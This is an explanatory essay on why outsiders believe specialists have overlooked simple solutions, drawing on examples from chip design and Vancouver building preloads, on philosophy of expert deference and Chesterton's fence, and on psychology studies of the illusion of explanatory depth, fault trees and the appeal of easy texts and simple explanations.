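# Why non-experts think specialists missed the obvious, and when they are right

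## What does it mean to say that the experts missed something obvious?

People who know little about a field often believe that its specialists have overlooked a simple and better way of doing things. This belief comes up in talk about cars, construction, software, medicine and government, often as a question beginning "Why don't they just". Psychologists have studied the confidence behind such questions, and philosophers have asked when a layperson can reasonably disagree with a specialist. The subject became practically important during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people without training in public health, and some scientists from other fields, argued, sometimes correctly, that the health authorities had got simple things wrong.

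*Cocktail party ideas* describes a question about Centaur, a processor firm where its author, Dan Luu, was working as an engineer. The firm had not yet shipped a chip with two cores, the parts of a processor that carry out instructions. A student who had nearly finished a doctorate in computer architecture at a top school asked why Centaur didn't "just staple two cores together" as Intel and AMD had done, and called it an easy win. Centaur had already been working on the change for more than a year.

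Most of that work lay in the memory system. Each core keeps copies of data in a cache, a small, fast store nearby. If one core changes a value, the other may keep reading an old copy, so the designers need a protocol that carries every change to the other caches, and rules for what each core may see. Then they have to check that the protocol works regardless of the order of events. Manerkar, Lustig and colleagues (2015), in *CCICheck*, called this checking "a major challenge", partly because the specifications are often informal or incomplete and partly because the methods scale badly.

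Luu's rough guess is that going from one core to several at least doubles the testing and verification, which already take up most of the design effort on a chip. This is one engineer's estimate, but industry figures make it plausible that the extra work would be substantial. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, put verification at roughly half of project time and found most projects behind schedule. At that share, doubling the verification would lengthen a project by about half even if the second core needed no design work. Mistakes are also common. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which announced the same survey, only 5% of respondents working on integrated circuits reported that the first manufactured version had succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024.

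Luu's other main example is the large heap of sand that sits for months on many building sites around Vancouver while nothing else seems to happen. The Tyee's *Richmond Ziggurats* (2022) explains why. Richmond stands mostly on an island in the Fraser River delta, with bedrock more than 200 metres down and wet, loose sand and silt above it. A building would sink without work to firm up the ground, so contractors pile up sand, sometimes over 30 feet high, and leave it for five to eight months. The weight of this heap, which builders call a preload, squeezes water out of the soil and packs it firmly enough to carry a building. Every two weeks someone reads a gauge to see how far the ground has dropped.

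The principle is easy to grasp once explained, but it does not tell anyone how much sand to use or how long to wait. According to Geotechnical News (2016), the sand has to outweigh the heaviest load that the ground will later carry by a suitable margin. Predicting how much the ground will settle is harder. In *Site Preparation for Vancouver Airport Designer Outlet Centre, Richmond, BC*, Zergoun, Rivera Cruz and Yip tracked a preload from January to June 2013 and extended the trend to 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The extended trend gave 100 to 325 millimetres of settlement under the preload, and 20 to 65 millimetres after its removal. But a few months of loading does not show what the deep layers will do, and the engineers' theoretical analysis put settlement after construction at 200 to 300 millimetres. A passer-by who understood what the sand was for and read the graph correctly would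 still have given a figure several times too low.

### The parts of the claim

The student was making an overlooked-alternative claim, meaning a claim that specialists have failed to see or adopt a simple option that is better than what they do. Such a claim has four parts: the option exists, it is better than current practice, specialists do not use it, and a given explanation accounts for why they do not. Each part can be false while the others are true, though people tend to treat them as one.

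At Centaur the option existed and was worth having. The student wrongly believed that nobody was pursuing it, an easy mistake for anyone who sees a firm's products but not its unfinished projects. The complaint about the sand is mistaken in a similar way, because the heap of sand is itself the work.

EEJournal's *Why Don't They Just…* recounts a conversation with a man who asked why carmakers don't run cars on solar cells on their roofs, in a tone implying that the engineers were idiots. Even ideal cells covering an area that size could not collect the energy a car needs. Before the writer could explain this, the man's friend said that oil companies had the government in their pocket and would never allow it. The two explanations fit together poorly, since nobody would need to suppress an idea that the engineers were too stupid to think of. The two men agreed anyway, and neither had checked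 whether the idea would work.

An outsider who says an organisation missed a better option can be right that it would work better once in place but wrong that switching is worth the money and effort. Simple Thread's *Why Don't They Just…* describes a friend who saw an ancient checkout system in a large shop and wondered why the company didn't replace it. The writer, who helps large organisations modernise their software, thinks the friend was right about the long run, because a new system would be easier to learn and could do more. But it would also need new connections to the shop's inventory, logistics and accounting systems, new training, and possibly new hardware and renegotiated union contracts. The writer also suspects that earlier attempts had failed. These are informed guesses, since nobody asked the shop.

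### Overlooked, rejected or blocked

If specialists really do leave a promising option unused, there are three possible explanations, and each reflects very differently on them. They may never have thought of the option (overlooked), they may have considered it and turned it down (rejected), or they may favour it but be unable to act on it (blocked).

To show that a field overlooked something, a critic has to search wherever a discussion of it would have been recorded, and ask people who would remember one. Specialists do sometimes miss things. A low-temperature physicist with nearly ten years' experience wrote to Luu about keeping quantum-computing equipment cold. Heat flow at those temperatures follows well-known laws, usually of the form P = aTⁿ, where P is the heat flow and T the temperature. The exponent n is known for each kind of heat transport, but the factor a depends on details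 such as the type and number of screws, and physicists can usually guess it only to within a factor of ten, sometimes two. After more than a year of careful modelling, the physicist's team found what the physicist called massive misconceptions among people with 15 to 20 years in the field. Those misconceptions had done little harm in academic laboratories, where the experiments were simpler. The evidence is one anonymous letter, but by its account the team found the errors by doing modelling that the other specialists had skipped.

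Judging a rejection requires different evidence, namely the decision, the reasons for it, and some check on whether those reasons still hold. But people seldom write down what they decided not to do. In the discussion under *Chesterton's Missing Fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter describes a programmer who weighs several designs, builds one and leaves no note about the rest. A successor then wonders why the first programmer didn't think of an obvious feature, when that programmer had considered it carefully and seen that it would cause harm. Another commenter replies that sometimes the earlier programmer never thought of it, and that at the commenter's last workplace the usual explanation was either this or the age of the code. Without a note, the successor cannot tell whether the feature was rejected or never considered.

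When something blocks an option, the relevant evidence is what specialists recommend and who or what stops them. Luu reports driving around with a geophysics engineer who could point to bumps in the road and explain what caused them. Sometimes the cause was a politically motivated decision to ignore the geotechnical engineers (the specialists in soil and rock). Soil investigation is slow and looks like idleness, so people get angry and press politicians to shorten it. The project may then hit unexpected ground conditions and need expensive rework, in which case public impatience has caused some of the delay that the public complains about.

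The theory that oil companies are holding back the solar car is also a claim that somebody is blocking an option, so its supporters need documents or witnesses. The EEJournal writer, an engineer, reports never having heard an instruction not to invent something. That is weak evidence against a conspiracy, but the two men offered no evidence that one exists.

Blocked options are also the reason to distinguish expert consensus, the view of the large majority of specialists on a question, from an agency's official position. The two can differ, and someone who attacks the agency may agree with most specialists.

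### Why a subject looks simpler from outside

Luu argues that people who understand a topic superficially assume it is only as complex as their understanding of it, so they do not feel that anything is missing. He reached this view by asking people at parties how their proposals would work. In areas he knew, they generally could not say which smaller problems a solution would have to solve. This evidence is informal and comes from people in his social circle who had volunteered an opinion, but the experiments he cites on people's ability to draw a working bicycle suggest the same thing.

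Luu thinks the critics are sometimes right about the outcome. Civil engineers also tell him that modern construction is wasteful, but they give different reasons from the ones he hears at parties. He suggests that regulation and fear of lawsuits push builders in the United States and Canada to spend more on reducing risk than the lives saved would justify, compared with other uses of the money. Luu is not a civil engineer, so this is also an outsider's claim, though better informed than most.

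Specialists make the same mistake about the fields next to their own. Luu's example is simultaneous multithreading (SMT), a technique that lets one core run several streams of instructions at once. A computer architect can see perhaps 20% more performance for a few percent more chip area, and overlook how much harder the chip becomes to verify, because the extra logic runs through everything. Intel put SMT into its Pentium 4 but left it switched off in the first generation, which had serious bugs and was too complex to verify in time. Luu knows of several later attempts elsewhere that failed completely because the architects, who were working professionals and could have learned from Intel's experience, had not allowed for the extra verification work.

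### Experts, outsiders and dependence

Cases like these show why a job title is a poor definition of expertise. An expert, or specialist, is someone with enough of a field's evidence, and enough skill in weighing it, to answer the field's questions reliably. This definition follows the philosopher Thomas Grundmann. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes him as attributing superior judgement to two independent factors, a person's evidence and their competence in reasoning. An outsider is anyone who judges a question without that evidence or skill, so an expert in one field can be an outsider in another. Adjacent experts are outsiders with expertise in a field that bears on the question. The architects who added SMT were roughly adjacent experts in relation to verification.

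Everyone is an outsider on nearly everything, and the philosopher Hardwig explains in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) why this is unavoidable. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. Suppose A has evidence for a statement, and B has none but has good reason to think A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that B then has good reason to believe the statement too, even if B could not repeat the inquiry, judge its quality or follow its reasoning. He thinks denying this would lead to the absurd conclusion that the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

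Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory in the ways the result might require.

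Deference means adopting a view because experts hold it, without judging the evidence oneself. Hardwig, who argues for deference, writes that a layperson may raise a devastating objection or imagine an alternative, but only someone with the expert's training can assess its worth. By this argument, the student at Centaur was entitled to suggest a second core but had to let the engineers judge whether adding one was easy. Hardwig allows exceptions where the layperson has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying, protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. When experts are divided, he advises suspending belief if possible.

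The argument depends on a condition that Hardwig states himself, that experts are more likely to be right when a question needs sustained inquiry and such inquiry actually helps to settle it. Not every field with credentials meets that condition. His rule also makes specialists the judges of complaints against themselves, and its exception for bias helps only outsiders who can detect bias from outside the field. Philosophers have since argued over how far outsiders may go. Part of that debate is about epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgement in a field where one lacks the evidence or skill to judge.

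### Chesterton's fence

An outsider who is unwilling simply to defer can at least find out why the current practice exists. The classic argument for doing so, now known as *Chesterton's fence*, comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who was defending the family household against reformers in *The Thing* (1929). He imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he doesn't see the use of it. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he finds out what it is for. Somebody had a reason to build the fence, so if it looks entirely pointless, the observer has probably missed something. Simple Thread suggests that anyone puzzled by an odd practice ask what would have to be true for it to make sense.

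The argument requires an inquiry but does not determine its result. Chesterton says that someone who knows the purposes of an institution may find that they were bad from the start, have become bad, or no longer apply. Kevin Corcoran makes this point in Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence* against people who use the fence to defend economic regulation. He says that critics of regulation have already studied where the rules came from and concluded that lobbyists obtained many of them for their own protection. Corcoran takes a side in that dispute, but he reads Chesterton's passage correctly. Simple Thread also concedes that the reason behind a practice is sometimes apathy or ignorance.

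Nobody in this debate has counted how often the reason turns out to be a good one. In *The problem with Chesterton's Fence*, another LessWrong discussion, one person objects that many changes which people resisted on these grounds turned out fine, but admits that this impression is very informal. A reply explains that such impressions can mislead because a house whose locks keep burglars out seems not to need locks.

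The fence applies most directly to overlooked-alternative claims when the outsider wants to remove something, because somebody must have put it there. Many outsiders want to add something instead, and a commenter on *Chesterton's Missing Fence* objects that the absence of a fence does not show that anyone decided against one. The presumption in favour of current practice is therefore weaker for additions, and much depends on how serious a mistake would be. A programmer who suspects that a missing feature was an oversight can often add it and take it out again if it causes trouble, but a highway department that skips the preload may have to rebuild the road.

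## Why do people not notice what they are missing?

Chesterton's advice helps only someone who has noticed the fence, and outsiders do not see most of the constraints on a specialist's work. *Cocktail party ideas* gives the example of programmers, who like to contrast their own changing requirements with the settled requirements of civil engineering. One programmer wrote that nobody thinks of moving the end of a bridge midway through construction. But Hillel Wayne, who interviewed people with experience of both trades, found a civil engineer who had had to move a bridge. Programmers complain that managers underestimate how complicated software is, but they do not seem to suspect that they underestimate civil engineering in the same way.

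Psychologists have studied people's failure to notice what they are missing, using zips, bicycles, cars that won't start and an imaginary school as examples. Much of the work compares what people know, as measured by a test (objective knowledge), with what they believe they know (subjective knowledge).

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation,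 and rated their understanding again.

Participants in Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 study rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth, because people believe they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it. According to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*, a blog post about the paper, the drop was smaller but did not disappear when participants knew in advance that they would have to explain.

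People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). One likely reason is that people can easily check whether they know a fact or a procedure, but they rarely have to explain how a mechanism such as a zip works. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Hungary either comes up with a name or doesn't, and someone who cooks pasta soon finds out whether the method works.

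People also learn what a device does by using it, and may mistake this for knowing how it works. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024), the question "How does this work?" encourages this mistake. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants operating instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. When a psychologist asks people how well they understand a device, they may answer the easier question of how well they can use it. Similarly, the shopper who wondered about the ancient checkout system had learned what a checkout does, but customers never see what it is connected to.

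People overestimate their knowledge less after they try to explain it. Wilson and Marsh, in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, connect this drop to how complete people think their own explanation is. This makes sense, because people can see a missing step when they write an explanation down, but not when they only have a vague feeling of understanding.

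Other researchers have replicated the illusion but have had less success finding what makes it larger. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, observed it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in all. Feeling powerful made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor found no direct effect of cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory.

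Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, made a small change to the procedure and got a result that complicates the usual interpretation. Their participants rated how well they understood six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. In the first experiment, with 240 people, the average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the five they had not. Trying to explain one device, such as a zip, apparently also made people less sure that they understood others, such as helicopters.

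In two further experiments, Meyers and colleagues added a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The control group's ratings fell by 0.19 of a point in one experiment and 0.15 in the other. People who gave an explanation lowered their ratings of the explained item by 0.36 and 0.21. Part of the drop therefore comes from answering the same question twice, and the rest was small in these experiments. They used a shortened procedure without the test question or the expert's explanation, which may have weakened the effect.

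These results also raise doubt about whether the illusion is specific to mechanisms. Meyers and colleagues cannot tell whether a failed explanation exposes many separate illusions at once or the illusion is ordinary overconfidence. They cite an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, also lowered people's ratings of their other knowledge. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose confidence because they have discovered a gap in their knowledge.

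### Drawing a bicycle

Changes in self-ratings cannot show how much people actually know. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson tested people's knowledge directly by giving them an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asking them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She also asked them to pick the correct version of each part from four pictures, so that she could tell ignorance from bad drawing. She counted only errors that would seriously impair a bicycle: a frame that joined the two wheels and made steering impossible, pedals that could not drive the chain, or a chain in the wrong place, usually looped around both wheels.

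Of 81 people who did not know what Lawson was testing, 44% made at least one such error in their drawing. She then told another 94 people that she didn't care about wobbly lines and wanted them to think about what the pedals and chain do, and 60% of them made an error. That is about 56 people, though Luu misreads the percentage as 60 of the 94 participants.

The 60% figure also depends on who took part. Among those who gave their sex, 67 were women and 24 were men, and 75% of the women made a drawing error, compared with 25% of the men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%. Lawson thinks the mix of men and women largely explains why the hint appeared to make people worse. Luu's main point still holds after these corrections, since nearly all the participants had learned to ride a bicycle.

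The participants barely noticed how badly they had done. The group of 94 rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at 4.2 out of 7 on average before the task and 4.0 afterwards, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some remarked that they had known less than they thought. But nobody had marked their drawings, and a person who believes that the chain goes around both wheels won't see a mistake in a drawing that shows it that way.

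Lawson also tested 68 experienced cyclists, and only 9% made a drawing error. Among 58 non-experts who could look at a real bicycle while they drew, 16% did. So the task was not especially hard. People seem to remember very little about a bicycle because they can look at one whenever they need to. This works well enough for bicycles, but it fails with much specialist work, because looking doesn't always reveal what matters. For example, a visitor to a building site can see the sand but not the layers of silt under it.

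### Half of the arguments

An outsider often knows some of the considerations that bear on a decision but doesn't know what the others are. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) describes an experiment designed to reproduce this situation. Of the 1,501 people recruited online in the United States, 240 failed an attention check and were excluded. The remaining 1,261 read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay put and hope for rain, or merge with another school.

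A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 read only the arguments for merging and the neutral point, and 506 read only the arguments for staying separate and the neutral point. Nobody told these two groups that there were other arguments.

People who had read only half the arguments rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did, and themselves as just as competent to decide. But their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against it. On average, people in every condition also expected a majority of others to agree with them.

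One-sided readers were slightly more confident in their recommendation than the control group (0.71 versus 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). This comparison was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the results Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted. It does fit with a later drop in confidence, from 0.71 to 0.67, among the one-sided readers, about half of them, who went on to read the arguments they had missed.

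Gehlbach and colleagues wrongly expected these people to cling to their first opinion. Most did keep their original recommendation (64% of those who started with the case for merging and 68% of those who started with the case against), but enough switched to make the final recommendations indistinguishable from the control group's. In this experiment, people who did not know what they were missing responded reasonably once they were given the missing information. The school was fictional, though, and nobody had a history of arguing about it. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that this is why their result differs from that of a well-known 1979 study of capital punishment, about which many people already have strong opinions.

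Readers given only one side had no means of knowing that anything was missing, so a sceptic might call the main result trivial. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this as a limitation but reply that people are often in the same position in real life. A more specific objection is that their measure of adequacy combined ratings of quantity with ratings of relevance, importance and trustworthiness, and half of an article can be as trustworthy as the whole. But they also asked people directly whether they understood enough of the key details, and the answers averaged around two-thirds of the way up the scale both for those who had read half of the arguments and for those who had read all of them.

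When asked whether they still had questions, people in every group put themselves near the middle of the scale. They didn't think they knew everything, but they had no sense of how much was missing, so people who read half the arguments reported about as many open questions as people who read all of them.

### Deleting branches from a fault tree

A careful outsider might try to allow for problems that do not come to mind. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people do this. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The tree in the study showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief. A final branch covered all other problems. Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw it with three of the named branches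 removed. All of them estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

If people had allowed for the deleted branches, they would have moved those branches' whole share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for students and for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The expected shares in the table come from estimates by students or mechanics who saw the full tree.

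| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Expected share for "all other problems" | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Participants mostly reassigned the missing causes' share of failures to the causes they could see, even though they had been told that the list was probably incomplete. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, while those who saw it without the starting system, ignition and mischief blamed the battery for 43%.

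Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to missing branches as lay people, but their figures suggest a larger difference. When the same three branches were missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems", and the mechanics moved about 41%. The groups of mechanics were very small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports the same reading. It found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

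Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that availability was a broad problem. People judge a cause to be likely if it comes to mind easily, and seeing a branch on the page brings its causes to mind. Ambiguity about where a cause belongs made the problem worse. Someone who thinks of a fault from a deleted branch may file it under a remaining branch, in which case they have noticed more than the percentages suggest.

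In a second study, participants who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start. Someone who can think of three obstacles to a plan may likewise think it safer than someone who can think of six does, and may feel thorough after dealing with all three. If so, Luu's party guests would have seen little reason to expect difficulties, because they could not say which smaller problems their proposals had to solve.

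### Watching and reading

Exposure to a subject can make the problem worse. In *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien reported six experiments, with 2,225 participants in all, on what people think they learn by watching someone else perform a skill. The more people watched, the more they believed they could do it themselves, but watching did not improve their performance at throwing darts, moonwalking or playing an online mirror-tracing game. Kardas and O'Brien argue that viewers learn which steps to take but not how it feels to take them. People who had watched a juggler became less optimistic about their own progress after just holding the pins, which supports this explanation.

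These were mostly physical skills, and much of what specialists do is not physical. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) describes a similar risk with explanations. Viewers can follow what happens on the screen and wrongly assume they understand the mechanism behind it. A good explainer video is also short and easy to follow, so it leaves out most of the difficulties.

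More information does not reliably correct overconfidence either. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) describes a classic study in which Oskamp gave clinicians the details of a single patient in stages. With each stage, the clinicians became considerably more confident in their diagnosis but only modestly more accurate. In the school experiment, by contrast, confidence fell when people read more. The difference may be that Gehlbach and colleagues gave people arguments for the other side, whereas clinicians can often fit further details about a patient into the diagnosis they already favour. If so, an outsider who reads widely in support of one proposal may become more confident without learning what is wrong with it.

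Easy access to information may have a similar effect. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people partly feel they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system, and that illusions of understanding will grow as access becomes easier. This is a forecast, and people may instead use the same tools to look for objections.

### Specialists have gaps too

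Specialists can also be too sure of what they know in their own fields. Slovic and colleagues cite a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Because all seven were judging the same embankment, their misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven independent ones. Still, the test involved the kind of ground problem that a passer-by would leave to these engineers.

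*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) suggests that scientists' explanations may be about as coarse as lay people's. It attributes the success of science to the way scientists learn to draw on what other people understand, as Hardwig's 99 physicists had to. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) adds that every causal explanation is incomplete, because the world has more causes and conditions than anyone can list. It argues that scientists can guard against the illusion by treating explanations as provisional and by using formal models and preregistration (publishing predictions before collecting the data). These methods expose gaps that would otherwise stay hidden. Engineers face a harsher test, because a chip with a faulty memory protocol eventually gives wrong answers, while an outsider who explains at a party how to build one never gets this correction.

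Across the experiments, people who didn't know about a constraint usually didn't notice that they were missing anything. An outsider's feeling of understanding the problem is therefore weak evidence that the experts missed something. The outsider may still be right, because someone who is ignorant of most of a field can find a real mistake in it.

Most of these tasks also gave participants no expert to disagree with. People who drew the chain around both wheels were not claiming that bicycle makers put it in the wrong place, and people who read about the fictional school did not have to reject a water engineer's advice. Earlier work by Meyers and colleagues did involve experts. After failing to explain an economic issue, people revised their opinions more when they learned what economists thought than when they learned that members of the public thought the same. But nobody in that work had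 claimed that the economists had overlooked anything. Someone who makes that claim is judging the experts as well as the problem, and needs to explain why people who have studied it for years would miss the answer.

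## Why is a simple account of the experts' mistake persuasive?

Outsiders often need only a few words to describe the better option and explain why the experts don't use it. In the conversation about solar cars, the option took one sentence, and so did each explanation: the engineers were idiots, or the oil companies would never allow it. Psychologists have studied several things that could make such accounts attractive, including how easy they are to read, how few causes they name and how they portray the people who disagree.

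### Easy texts

In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues had laypeople read arguments for invented medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with everyday words in their place. The medical question was equally complex in both versions, so the easy one did not make a lay reader better able to judge it. But people who read the easy arguments agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own verdict and felt less need to ask an expert. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

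The same group tested real articles in *When science becomes too easy* (2017). According to Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 German adults imagined a friend with a health question, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read one published article on each of four questions, two from outlets for medical professionals and two from the popular press, without being told the sources. They agreed more with the popular articles, felt more confident after reading them and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Real articles are closer to what people usually read, but the popular and professional ones may differ in more than vocabulary, for example in how many caveats they keep.

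The researchers suggest that a simplified text may give readers "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*). If so, easy texts would add to the illusion of information adequacy.

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), a later study by members of the group, describes the earlier effects as medium to large. It tested 43 German students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read two short texts that supported claims fitting this belief (that the cause is methane emissions or deforestation) and two that supported claims contradicting it (that the cause is the sun or the earth's orbit). One text in each pair was easy and the other difficult. The table shows the students' average ratings after reading, on scales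 from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Believed claim, easy text | Believed claim, difficult text | Disbelieved claim, easy text | Disbelieved claim, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Trust in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

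For the believed claims, the easy text shifted the first three ratings by a little over half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much ratings vary) and the rating of the author's credibility by nearly a full one. For the disbelieved claims, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the results fit an easiness effect limited to claims readers already accept.

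That conclusion is weaker for agreement than for the other ratings, because the students also rated the claims before reading, so we can measure how their agreement changed. For claims they already believed, agreement barely changed after an easy text (up 0.05) and fell by 0.51 after a difficult one. For claims they disbelieved, it rose by 0.53 after an easy text and by 0.07 after a difficult one. The easy text's advantage was about half a point in both cases, but for the believed claims it came almost entirely from the difficult text lowering agreement.

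Other groups have had mixed results. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 students animated summaries of four psychology studies, either in plain language or in the wording of the scientific abstracts. On seven-point scales, the students who watched the plain versions rated the studies as more credible (5.16 against 4.56) and felt better able to evaluate them (3.52 against 3.11). They did not feel significantly more able to make a decision without further information (3.14 against 2.92). Both groups' confidence was below the middle of the scale, so the plain versions only made students less unsure of themselves. A video warning about the easiness effect made no difference.

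Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, varied the amount of jargon in a text for a much larger sample of 1,192 people and could not reproduce the harmful effects. The easiness effect is therefore probably smaller or less general than the early experiments suggested. Plain writing also has benefits. König, Altenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *How to Communicate Science to the Public?*, reviewed 171 publications and recommended avoiding jargon, partly because readers then feel they understand more, though the evidence on whether they know more is mixed.

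The easiness effect may arise because readers take a simple text as a sign of a simple subject, or because they mistake ease of reading for knowledge of their own. Frauhammer and Neubaum (2023), in *Metacognitive effects of attitudinal (in)congruence on social media*, favour the second explanation and found that agreement can have a similar effect. They showed 1,258 people a political post with six comments that all matched or all contradicted the reader's opinion. People who saw matching comments found them slightly easier to read and rated their own knowledge of the issue slightly higher, both by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although both groups should have learned the same amount from the comments. The two men who agreed about solar cars may likewise have felt better informed about engineering afterwards.

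Technical language can also make a poor explanation more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, report nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One circular explanation of why some sweets give off sparks when crushed said only that crushing them can produce visible light. People found it more satisfying when it also mentioned colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves, because they assumed that the technical terms filled the gap in the explanation. Invented terms had the same effect. Adding jargon to an explanation that already gave every step did not make it more satisfying, and the effect on circular explanations shrank when people tried to write an explanation themselves.

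These results are compatible with the easiness effect, since plain words may make readers trust their own judgement, while jargon makes them trust an incomplete explanation. An outsider's proposal can benefit from both effects if it is written in plain language but uses one technical term in place of the difficult step.

### One cause or several

People also seem to like explanations that name few causes, at least in some situations. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine being a doctor to an alien with purple spots and sore "minttels". One disease always caused both symptoms, a second caused only the spots, and a third caused only the soreness. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the first disease alone.

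Choosing the single illness can be sensible. If the three illnesses are about equally rare, having one is much more likely than having two at once. Of the students who chose the single illness, 39% gave this sort of reason.

In later experiments, Lombrozo therefore told people how common each illness was. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) reports that participants accepted the two-illness explanation only if it was at least four times as probable as the single illness. Those who favoured the single illness also remembered it as more common than it was. But people gave up their preference for a single illness when the figures left no doubt that two illnesses were more probable.

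Other experiments have found the opposite preference. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* discusses work by Zemla and colleagues (2017), whose participants preferred explanations that gave several causes for one everyday event. The researchers concluded that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable. The article suggests that people may instead have learned that such events usually have several causes.

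To reconcile these findings, Johnson and colleagues argue that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts. Someone who is sneezing and has a stomach ache might have a cold, which is common but does not explain the stomach ache well. Allergies and a stomach virus are less common together, but would explain both symptoms. In their studies, people preferred simple explanations more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when they only sometimes did. The preference was also stronger for physical systems than for social ones.

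The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes produce the effects. In a study of 544 adults, Liquin and Lombrozo found that the preference was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, as in the alien's case. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect. When either of two causes would have been enough on its own, people preferred the explanation that included both.

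A complaint about experts often resembles the alien's illness. Someone who calls an agency incompetent can explain its delays, costs and strange rules with that one cause, when each might otherwise need its own explanation. These experiments suggest that people should find the single cause attractive, although none of the experiments tested a complaint about experts.

### Simple theories and simple proposals

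It is reasonable to prefer simple theories, because each additional assumption could be false. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a plane crash that has two possible explanations: either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both failed. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the first explanation starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second with 1 in 1,000,000. Either would certainly have caused a crash, so the simple explanation is 1,000 times as probable as the complex one.

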